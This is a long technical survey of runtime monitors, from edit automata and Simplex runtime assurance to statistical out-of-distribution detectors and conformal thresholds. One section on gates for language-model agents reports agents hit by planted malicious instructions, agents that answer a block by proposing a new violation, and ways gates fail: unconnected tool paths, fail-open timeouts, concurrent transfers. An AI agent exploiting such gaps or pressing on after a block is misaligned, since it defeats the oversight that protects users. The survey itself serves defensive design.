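*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes more powerful monitors, which can not only halt the program but also suppress an action, insert one, or do both. A monitor should be sound, meaning everything it outputs satisfies the requirement, and transparent, meaning it preserves the meaning of runs that were already acceptable.

The main example is a market in which anyone who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples. When a customer takes apples, a monitor that can only halt the program has no good response. If it allows the action, the customer may never pay, and if it halts the program, it may stop a customer who was about to pay. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold back the taking of the apples. If the customer then pays, the monitor releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels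 the transaction. The same method works for any property of finite runs that a computer can check. The monitor holds back all actions until the run so far satisfies the property, then releases them.

This only works if the actions can wait. A program often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next, and the monitor then has to let each valid action through immediately. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, all their monitors enforce exactly the safety properties if the program might attempt any sequence of actions, so the extra powers add nothing. A monitor can enforce more if some sequences are known to be impossible. For example, if an earlier tool has made sure that every program closes its files on exit, a monitor can safely let a program open a file, even though leaving it open at exit would be a violation.

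A monitor may also be unable to produce the action it needs to insert, for instance because it lacks a password. Someone must decide what the correction should be, too. Cassar points out that a designer who writes such a monitor directly must specify both the requirement and where to suppress or insert actions.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains the problem with deadlines by separating controllable events, which a monitor can prevent by halting the system, from events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

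A halting monitor can enforce a safety property only if every violation happens at an event it controls. For example, it can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure. It can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can block the login. It can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of a request. If three ticks pass after the request without a delivery, the run is still acceptable, but the fourth tick breaks the rule and the monitor can't stop that tick.

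Designers can use this test before writing any code. The rule "Send nothing after the user revokes access" passes because the monitor observes the revocation and controls whether anything is sent. "Answer every customer within an hour" fails unless the monitor can insert an acceptable answer itself before the hour is up.

### Gates for tool-using agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to gates that allow, block or replace a language-model agent's tool calls before they run. Many of these calls, such as sending an email or transferring money, are irreversible. Ray proves that if every check the gate makes on a call gives the correct result, the gate can enforce exactly the safety properties that its memory can track. For example, it can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, because it only needs to keep a running total per recipient and day.

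A gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to decide when the agent proposes the payment. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run that would have been acceptable. A monitor that could delay the payment would avoid this problem by holding it until the confirmation came. Letting the gate substitute a different call does not enlarge the set of properties it can enforce.

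Some rules also depend on judgments that software gets wrong. To enforce "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient", a monitor must recognise personal data, typically by using another model as a judge. Such a monitor must trade missed violations against false alarms, and Ray shows that no wrapper or combination of rules can improve on the best trade-off available from the same information. Small miss rates add up over repeated attempts. If the judge misses 5% of violations and the agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

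Ray tried to set thresholds for 23 judges that would guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, using 35 malicious and 97 ordinary instructions. For every judge, the resulting threshold blocked everything. This is weak evidence about the judges because the sample was too small. The method set each threshold using about 18 malicious instructions, and even for a judge that caught all 18, it could only guarantee a miss rate of at most 1/19, or 5.3%.

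Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges have identical error rates, but after a blocked call, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Logs recorded without a gate therefore cannot show how well a gate will work. In 949 test runs of an agent exposed to planted malicious instructions, a strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls and lowered the agent's task success from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, the gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, while 5 attacks succeeded only with it. A more lenient gate stopped 29 attacks, while 22 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the agent's reaction to being blocked, though some could be due to chance if the agent's outputs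 vary between runs.

### When blocking guarantees prevention

Ferrando states conditions under which a gate prevents every violation. Let *L* be the set of acceptable sequences of completed effects, where an effect is something the agent has actually done, such as a repair or a payment. The empty sequence is in *L*, and so is every prefix of a sequence in *L*. Let *u* be the sequence completed so far and *x* the effect that the agent now requests. The theorem makes four assumptions:

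1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. The system handles decisions and effects one at a time, so the gate checks *x* against the true *u*.
3. The gate rejects *x* whenever *ux* is not in *L*.
4. A rejection or a failure of the gate always blocks the effect.

Then every sequence of completed effects is in *L*. The proof is by induction. At the start, the completed sequence *u* is empty and therefore in *L*. If the gate blocks a request, *u* does not change, so it stays in *L*. If the gate releases *x*, then *ux* is in *L*, because otherwise *x* could not have happened under assumptions 3 and 4.

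Each assumption can fail in ordinary ways.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every effect passes through the gate | The agent starts a repair from a command line that nobody connected to the gate | The repair happens without a check |
| 2. One decision at a time | The gate checks two $60 transfers simultaneously against a $100 limit | Each transfer passes, and together they exceed the limit |
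| 3. The gate rejects every bad request | A label wrongly marks a report as free of secrets | The gate releases the report |
| 4. Rejection and failure both block | The monitor times out and the system fails open | The effect happens without a verdict |

The transfer problem is easy to miss because a log that lists both transfers in the right order does not prevent it. To prevent it, the gate has to check and release each transfer as one indivisible step, or reserve the money when it approves the transfer. Assumption 3 also requires the monitor's view to contain enough information to answer correctly, which is the observation condition from the previous section.

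The theorem does not cover a gate that replaces a request with a different one, unless the gate also checks the replacement. It also does not guarantee that a gate is useful, since a gate that blocks everything satisfies the theorem.

### Attempts and completed actions

The sequence *u* contains only completed effects, so the system has to record attempts separately. If the transfer limit were $100 and the gate blocked a transfer of $150, a monitor that counted the blocked attempt as spending would refuse every later transfer that day, although no money had moved. Counting a requested checkpoint as a completed one is more dangerous, because an agent could ask for a checkpoint, fail to create it, and still get permission for the repair. Ferrando's monitor therefore counts approvals and checkpoints only when they complete, but checks repairs and reports when the agent requests them.

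The blocked attempts still belong in the audit log, because a reviewer may want to know that an agent tried the same forbidden transfer ten times. Clearing the monitor's memory after each blocked attempt would be unsafe because, as Ferrando notes, it could also erase the record of an approval or its revocation.

Tool calls that time out are harder to classify. A bank may have carried out a transfer even though its confirmation never arrived. The cautious choice is to count an uncertain transfer towards the limit but not to treat an uncertain approval as given.

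The log should also show whether the monitor could have stopped each operation. An engineer can set up Ferrando's software only to observe requests made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call external tools. In that setup, the software can record a request before it runs and mark the entry "before", even though it could not have blocked the request.

### The Simplex design

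Blocking works well for a payment, because a blocked payment leaves everything as it was. But a car at speed keeps moving even when the monitor blocks a command, so another controller has to steer and brake. The usual solution is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

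Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They start a timer and run the fast program, which can rearrange the list but cannot add, change or delete items. If the fast program finishes in time, a simple check shows whether the list is in order. If it is late or the order is wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

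A controller's commands are harder to check, since there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is for the monitor to reject any command that might put the system in a state from which the simple controller could not keep it stable, and to allow every other command. The complex controller may therefore make mistakes, as long as the simple one can recover from them. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

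ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, defines a runtime assurance architecture of this kind. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) bases a design on it for a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. The network's output normally passes through a switch to the aircraft's controller. A monitor receives the network's outputs, the aircraft's signals and trusted outside data, such as pilot input or readings from redundant sensors. If the monitor detects a violation, it can turn the switch to a fallback, which might estimate the aircraft's position from its earlier position and its motion, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

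The safety argument for such a system resembles Ferrando's induction. Let *R* be a set of safe states from which the fallback can keep the system inside *R*. The system starts in *R*. At each check, the monitor allows the AI's command only if the system will certainly be in *R* at the next check and remain safe until then. Otherwise the fallback takes over and, by the definition of *R*, keeps the system in *R*. The system is therefore in *R* at every check and safe between checks. This argument depends on a reliable prediction of the next state and a fallback that works when needed. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller must always run on time.

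### How early the rule must fire

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback can recover as long as there is enough room to stop. If *v* is the speed, *a* the braking deceleration and *t* the delay before braking starts, the rule has to fire at a distance of at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, the car travels 5 m before it starts to brake and 10 m while braking, so the rule must fire 15 m before the obstacle. If the monitor waits 5 s for a person to approve the braking, the car travels another 50 m, and the rule must fire 65 m before the obstacle.

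| Speed | Braking | Automatic response | With 5 s for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 15 m | 65 m |
| 10 m/s, slippery road | 2.5 m/s² | 25 m | 75 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 50 m | 150 m |

These distances also limit how fast the car may drive. If its sensors detect obstacles reliably at 40 m, it can stop in time from about 17.7 m/s with automatic braking, but only from about 6.5 m/s if a person has to approve the braking first. It is usually better to let the monitor brake immediately and then ask a person whether the car may continue.

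Waiting for more evidence also uses up that distance. In the 0.2 s that the drone rule waits for its three readings, this car would travel another 2 m. One rule from He and colleagues waits much longer, raising an alarm only if the aircraft's heading stays more than 10° off for over 10 seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would have drifted at least 8.7 m sideways by then. This may be acceptable in the middle of a wide runway but not near its edge, so the designer would also need a rule about position.

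A tighter threshold gives more time to recover but causes more interruptions. He et al. simulated many runs with different starting positions and headings. The aircraft stayed within 30 feet of the centre line in almost none of them, and within 40 feet in about half. A monitor with a 30-foot limit would therefore have taken control from the network in nearly every run. If the fallback has to take over at 30 feet to recover in time, the network must steer better before the monitor can be useful.

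### Switching and filtering

In the Simplex design, the fallback replaces the AI completely. A safety filter instead changes the AI's command only as much as safety requires. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, describes both. It calls the filter an active set invariance filter, because the filter keeps the system inside a chosen set of safe states. At each step, the filter looks for the command *u* that is closest to the AI's command *u*ₐᵢ among those that keep the system in the set:

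minimise (*u* − *u*ₐᵢ)², subject to the next state being in *R*.

Suppose a car at 10 m/s is 14 m from an obstacle, can brake at up to 5 m/s², and gets a new command every 0.5 s that takes effect immediately. The AI's next command is to hold speed. After half a second the car would be 9 m from the obstacle and would need 10 m to stop, so the monitor cannot allow the command. A switching monitor hands over to the fallback, which brakes at 5 m/s². A filter instead changes the command to brake at only 0.91 m/s². With the filter, the car is travelling at 9.55 m/s half a second later and is 9.11 m from the obstacle, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop.

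The filter's response is gentler at first, but it leaves no margin, so the car must brake fully from the next step on. If the road is slightly more slippery than the model assumes, the car will hit the obstacle. Designers can avoid this by adding a margin so that the filter starts correcting earlier.

Filters suit tasks in which the AI's command is usually nearly right, because they leave most of it intact. However, they have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and sometimes no command keeps the system in the set, so a filter still needs a fallback. Switching is simpler to verify, since engineers can test the fallback on its own, but a sudden change of controller can be rough. The designer also has to decide when to return control to the AI. If the same threshold governs both taking control and returning it, a system near that threshold may switch back and forth. A stricter threshold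 for returning control avoids this.

### Commands that are safe for the vehicle but not for its task

A car can avoid every collision and still fail its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies such failures in a driving simulator. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a fuel budget. Tsai and Hariri inserted faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste fuel, often without any risk of a collision.

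Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command that would make the vehicle unsafe or the task impossible. They compared it with other monitors on 108 runs each.

| Monitor | Task success | Task faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Prediction, vehicle safety only | 48% | 0% |
| Task rules, current state only | 44% | 41% |
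| Prediction, vehicle safety and task | 73% | 59% |

The vehicle-only monitors scored zero because they had no information about the task. The monitor that checked only the current state detected 41% of the faults but did not improve task success, because it often intervened too late to save the task. Task success was 52% when the new monitor predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four, and it hardly rose with longer predictions. The number of fallback takeovers also fell, from about 17 to 5 per run.

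The remaining failures had more to do with recovery than with detection. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri examined, the fallback had taken over but the task still failed, and in 24 of them the vehicle also became unsafe. The fallback could only slow down and follow the lane, and 21 of the 30 runs involved dense traffic. A fallback that could plan a new route would have helped more in these cases than a better monitor.

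The study tested only the kinds of faults that the new monitor checks for, so the improvement would probably be smaller for unanticipated faults. It still shows that a monitor needs separate rules for whether the vehicle is safe and whether the task is still possible, and that the task rule has to account for future conditions.

### When stopping is not a safe action

The braking calculation assumed that a stationary car is safe. This is reasonable on an empty road but not on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. Even a slow, cautious manoeuvre can cause harm if the system has misunderstood the situation, as in the 2023 Cruise collision, when a driverless car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. Aircraft in flight cannot stop, so collision-avoidance systems issue instructions to climb or descend.

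Stopping can also cause problems in software. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that acquires a resource, uses it and releases it. If a monitor halts the program for using the resource too often, the resource is never released, and other programs may have to wait indefinitely. A monitor that can insert actions can release the resource before it halts the program. Similarly, halting an agent while it moves records between two databases may leave some records in both or in neither. Undoing or completing the move may be safer, but the monitor then needs permission to do so.

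A safer fallback often needs more time and more working equipment. A car that stops in its lane needs little more than brakes. To reach a lay-by 200 m away at 10 m/s, it needs about 20 seconds of working steering and reliable perception, and a perception fault may be the reason the monitor took control. Designers can prepare several fallbacks so that the system can use the best one its remaining sensors support. The monitor then has to check the fallback's equipment as well as the AI for faults while the AI is still driving. If it detects a steering failure only after the handover, the car can't reach the lay-by, even though the monitor reserved enough distance.

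## How statistical monitors detect unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

The conditions so far compare measured quantities, such as distances or step counts, with limits that an engineer can write down. Nobody can write such a condition for "the image shows a pedestrian and the model has missed her". *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centre line. Engineers can easily state a requirement for the aircraft, such as that the offset must not exceed 2.5 m for more than 10 time steps. But they don't fully know the conditions under which the network's estimates are correct, which may involve the weather, the time of day or skid marks.

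A statistical monitor uses a score in place of the missing rule. The score is usually low in normal operation and higher when something is unusual. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, call such scores surrogates because they stand in for correctness. The condition is then that the score exceeds a threshold.

### Three targets

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of input that a monitor can look for: inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD); out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data; and out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, on which the particular model gives a wrong answer. Their example is a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its ODD includes clear daylight, a fully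 visible runway and a roll angle of at most 10°. The cases below are invented examples for that system.

| Image | Inside the ODD | Like the training data | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft rolled by 15°, runway found | no | no | yes |
| Runway in a desert, all training runways among fields, runway found | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary runway, but the model marks a road beside it | yes | yes | no |

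Familiar images can also lie outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked a published set of 12,212 training images against their ODD and found that only 64% were inside it. They removed the rest before training.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) use small photographs of animals and vehicles to illustrate the difference between unfamiliar inputs and errors. When they brightened the photographs by a factor of two, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would have been wrong four times out of five, because the network still classified those images correctly. The network also made errors on familiar images, such as labelling an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship. Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Even when the unfamiliar images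 showed classes that the network could not name, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images.

Unfamiliar inputs are still a useful warning sign. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a robot whose training data contained only white and grey towels. The robot could succeed with a towel of another colour, but it usually failed.

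Ordinary rules can often check the ODD. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) studies a drone that searches for people on a landing site. The monitor checks that the drone flies at 20 to 50 m, no faster than 10 m/s, with its camera tilted by at most 10°. The other two targets need statistical methods. Dario and colleagues use "OOD monitor" only for methods that examine just the input, and "OMS monitor" for any method that uses the model's internal values or outputs. An odd internal value may come from an odd input or from the model processing an ordinary input incorrectly. Most other papers call both kinds of monitor OOD detectors.

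### Ranges of simple image properties

The simplest statistical monitors compute a few numbers from the whole image. For the weld monitor described earlier, Kaakai and Raffi found the acceptable ranges by testing the model on altered images. Torens and colleagues derived theirs from the training images, using four properties:

- brightness, the mean grey value divided by 255;
- saturation, the mean colour saturation divided by 255;
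- entropy, −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), divided by its maximum of 8, where *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey value *i*;
- edges, the share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after a filter that highlights sharp changes.

Entropy serves as a measure of contrast, and a uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0. The engineers compute each property for every training image, fit a curve to the distribution and cut off the ends, where training examples are scarce, to get a range of accepted values. At runtime, the monitor flags an image if any property falls outside its range. If each of the four ranges excludes 1% of the training images, the combined rule excludes between 1% and 4% of them, depending on how much the exclusions overlap.

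Checking each property against its own range misses unusual combinations. For example, dark images and images with many edges may both be common, while dark images with many edges are rare. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average, given how the properties usually vary together. Engineers still use these checks because they need little computation and their alarms are easy to interpret. However, an empty landing site and one with a person lying on it can have nearly the same values for all four properties.

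### Distance in feature space

To take account of an image's content, a monitor can use the network's features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Researchers have applied the Mahalanobis distance to features since 2018. The designer runs the training images through the network and computes the mean feature vector *μ*_c for each class *c*, as well as a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. For a new image with features *z*, the score is

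the minimum over all classes *c* of (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to features that normally vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score for the first feature and 25 for the second.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that the Mahalanobis distance is still among the most effective scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs on large image collections, but that its performance varies greatly between networks. The paper traces this variation to feature vectors of very different lengths. Dividing each vector by its length improved the results consistently across 44 networks.

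The features still reflect only what the network needed for its own task. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025). The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. A randomly chosen dog looked more unusual than a randomly chosen image from the training classes only 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

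Newer monitors avoid this by taking features from a separate vision model trained on large and varied data. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) combined such features with a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how common a feature vector is in the training data. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar street scenes. The best combination let through 16% of scenes with unexpected obstacles on the road, compared with 78% for an older distance score that used the driving network's own features. It let through 35% of real rainy scenes.

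The monitor's alarms were also somewhat related to errors. A model trained on German streets scored 43.6 out of 100 at labelling the parts of images from Indian roads, and 49.4 on the quarter of those images that the monitor rated most familiar. That gain is too small to justify a vehicle discarding the other three quarters of its images.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds it. To detect unfamiliar inputs, engineers train the autoencoder only on nominal data and score each new input by the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. The method dates from the 1990s and assumes that the autoencoder will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. It can miss them if the autoencoder can rebuild almost anything, or if the important change affects only a few pixels.

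Ward, Ho and colleagues compared this score with newer ones on a two-armed robot that a technician controls remotely to plug in data-centre cables (*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, 2026). Their own monitor uses a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images and joint positions from recent ones.

| Score | Failed runs detected | False alarms on nominal runs |
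|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 46% | 19% |
| World model, prediction error | 88% | 12% |
| World model, its own estimate of uncertainty | 95% | 12% |

Ward and colleagues suggest that prediction error did worse than uncertainty because a prediction can match the outcome by chance. They evaluated on only nine failed runs and seven nominal ones, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the autoencoder and the world model is large. Uncertainty also rose during ordinary attempts to grasp a cable, because these were only a small part of the training data.

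Other recent detectors use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Earlier versions were slow because they ran the model many times per image. *SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) cuts the number of runs by an order of magnitude while staying close to the accuracy of the best earlier methods.

### Boxes around internal activations

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that uses the range of values each neuron in a chosen layer takes during training. For each class, the designer collects the layer's outputs for correctly classified training inputs and groups similar outputs into clusters. The smallest and largest value of each neuron in a cluster define a box.

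In their small example, four inputs of one class give the outputs (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48) at a layer with two neurons. The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network later assigns this class to a new input, the monitor accepts the answer when the layer's output is (0.45, 0.50) and rejects it when the output is (0.45, 0.40). The monitor checks only the boxes of the predicted class, so it also rejects the answer when the output falls only in another class's boxes.

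The check takes two comparisons per neuron and never rejects an input that the designer used to build the boxes. The designer can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. However, one odd training input can stretch a box over a large region with no other examples, so it matters to leave out misclassified inputs. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving them out raised the average share of errors detected from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct. The method is still in use, and Dario and colleagues build boxes from their runway detector's correct detections.

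### Output confidence

A classifier turns its raw class scores *z*ₖ into probabilities with the softmax function, *p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ)/Σ exp(*z*ⱼ). Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.94. A monitor can flag any input whose largest probability is below a threshold such as 0.9. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a simple baseline in 2017, and later variants use the raw scores directly. Li and colleagues note that the original version is still competitive with more elaborate ones on standard benchmarks.

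The class probabilities must add up to 1 even when no class fits. A network trained on cats and dogs may therefore label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. With a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, neither class gets a high probability, even though such digits are common in the training data. Li and colleagues count both cases as failures in detecting unfamiliar inputs. An alarm on the ambiguous digit is useful if the monitor is meant to detect errors, because the network may well be wrong about it. The confident mistake about the aeroplane goes undetected whether the monitor is meant to find errors or unfamiliar inputs.

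### Disagreement between models

Engineers can also train several models for the same task and measure how far their answers differ. Suppose five models estimate the probability that a person is on the landing site, and the monitor uses the standard deviation of their estimates as its score. Estimates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 give a score of 0.04, while estimates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 give 0.26. Monte Carlo dropout, a 2016 variant that takes less computation, runs a single network several times with different neurons switched off at random.

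Five models need about five times the computation of one, and they may all make the same mistake. If all five were trained on the same photographs of cats and dogs, they may all classify the aeroplane as a dog. Under Kaakai and Raffi's design principles, a monitor should not share a dangerous cause of failure with the AI it monitors, and models trained on the same data come close to breaking this principle. Ensembles are still in use, but newer designs such as Ward and colleagues' world model estimate uncertainty with a single network.

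### From a score to a threshold

Most of these scores have no natural limit, so the designer needs a way to choose one. A common method today is conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using only scores from nominal operation. The designer collects *n* nominal scores from data that did not train the monitor, sorts them, and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate *α*. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

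*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

With 999 scores and a target of 1%, *k* = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. The rule fires when a new score is higher.

The proof assumes that the new score is exchangeable with the old ones, which means that every order of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the 990th smallest old score only if it takes one of the ten ranks from 991 to 1,000, so the probability of a false alarm is 1%, or less if scores can tie. The proof does not depend on how the score works or how its values are distributed.

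The "+ 1" matters when there are few scores. With 100 scores and a 1% target, the threshold must be the largest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1/101. Using the 99th smallest score would double that rate. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a study of failure detection for robots, leaves out the correction and so describes its false-alarm rate as approximate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that no threshold can guarantee a rate below 1/(*n* + 1). A 1% guarantee therefore needs at least 99 nominal scores, and a 0.1% guarantee needs at least 999.

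The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of nominal scores the designer might have collected. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the collected scores happen to be low, every later input will look more unusual than it should. A threshold set from 999 independent scores typically has a long-run false-alarm rate between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

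Failures that slip into the nominal data usually push the threshold up because their scores are high, so the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports this effect in experiments. A false-alarm rate well below the target can therefore be a sign of badly cleaned data.

### What the guarantee covers

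Successive video frames fit the assumption of exchangeability poorly because each frame resembles the one before it. Torens and colleagues' drone processes 15 frames per second, so 999 frames cover only 67 seconds. If the designer collects them on a sunny morning, they contain almost no information about scores in the evening, so the actual false-alarm rate could be far above 1%.

Robotics researchers often reduce this problem by keeping only the highest score from each run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proves a bound on false alarms for this method that allows frames within a run to depend on each other, as long as the runs are exchangeable. The guarantee also becomes easier to use, because *α* now limits the share of successful runs that raise any alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), for example, sets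 its threshold so that about one successful run in ten raises an alarm.

Setting a threshold from whole runs requires designers to collect many runs instead of many frames. Ward and colleagues set their thresholds with seven nominal runs, which cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/8, or 12.5%. New runs also stop being exchangeable with the earlier ones when the hardware wears, the surroundings change or the robot gets a new task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that designers do not have data from unseen tasks when they set the threshold, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to those tasks.

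A single threshold for a whole run also has to be high enough for the moment when normal scores peak. If grasping normally produces high scores, the monitor may miss a failure that produces a moderate score when the robot should be at rest. Several of these robot monitors therefore use a threshold that changes over time, following the average score of normal runs at each step. This works best when all runs follow roughly the same schedule.

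Conformal prediction does not limit missed failures, because it uses no information about failures. A random score would satisfy the 1% limit on false alarms but flag only about 1% of failures. Engineers need examples of failures to estimate how many a monitor misses.

### Slow drift

A dirty lens or a gradual change in the surroundings may never push a single score over the threshold. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses instead. If *x*ₜ is the score at time *t*, *μ* its nominal mean and *a* a small allowance for normal variation, the sum is

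*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *a*),

and the monitor raises an alarm when *C*ₜ exceeds a limit *h*. Suppose a camera's daily blur score has a nominal mean of 0.20, the allowance is 0.02 and the limit is 0.10.

| Day | Blur score | Score − 0.22 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
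| 6 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.12, alarm |

A rule requiring a single score above 0.30 would not have fired. For independent, normally distributed scores, a common choice is an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of five standard deviations. The test then detects a rise of one standard deviation after about 10 readings and raises a false alarm about once in 940 readings. A rule that fires on any single reading three standard deviations above the mean takes about 44 readings to detect the same rise and raises a false alarm about once in 740 readings.

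Ward and colleagues warn that classical tests of this kind assume independent noise and stable conditions, which are rare in robotics. If the test ran on every frame, a few seconds of glare could push the sum past the alarm threshold. Testing daily or per-run averages is safer but delays the alarm.

A drift alarm is a reason for engineers to check the model on newly labelled examples, not proof that it has become less accurate. They might do this, for example, when a diagnostic model moves to a new hospital. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest recalibrating monitors at regular intervals. If engineers recalibrate without checking the model this way, they may set the new thresholds on data that has already drifted, and the monitor will then treat the degraded state as normal.

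### When failures are rare

A false-alarm rate that looks small can still make a monitor useless. Suppose it checks a system ten times a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check. That is 36,000 checks and 36 false alarms an hour. If the system fails once in 100 hours and the monitor detects 95% of failures, then 100 hours produce on average 3,600 false alarms and 0.95 real ones. The share of alarms that are real is

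0.95/(3,600 + 0.95) ≈ 1/3,800.

So few alarms are real that an operator who ignored every one would almost always be right. Better detection would hardly help, because even if a monitor caught every failure, only about one in 3,600 of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3.8 million checks.

Requiring several high scores in a row reduces false alarms, as in the drone example, but is less effective when false alarms come in clusters. The table compares independent false alarms with clustered ones, where each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next check. The overall false alarm rate is 0.1% per check in both cases, and each cluster counts as one alarm.

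| High scores required in a row | Least added delay | False alarms in 100 hours, independent | False alarms in 100 hours, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3,600 | 360 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.004 | 290 |
| 50 | 4.9 s | practically none | 2 |

In the clustered case, requiring three readings in a row removes only a fifth of the alarms. If fifty were required, about one alarm in three would be real, provided the monitor still detected 95% of failures. This would also delay each alarm by at least 4.9 s, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 49 m.

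The delay can be much longer if the score sometimes dips during a failure. If each check during a failure has an independent 95% chance of a high score, the monitor takes an average of 24 s to record 50 in a row. A rule that requires 45 high scores among the last 50 would usually fire within 5 s, but it would also raise some additional false alarms. Both rules miss failures that end before enough high scores accumulate.

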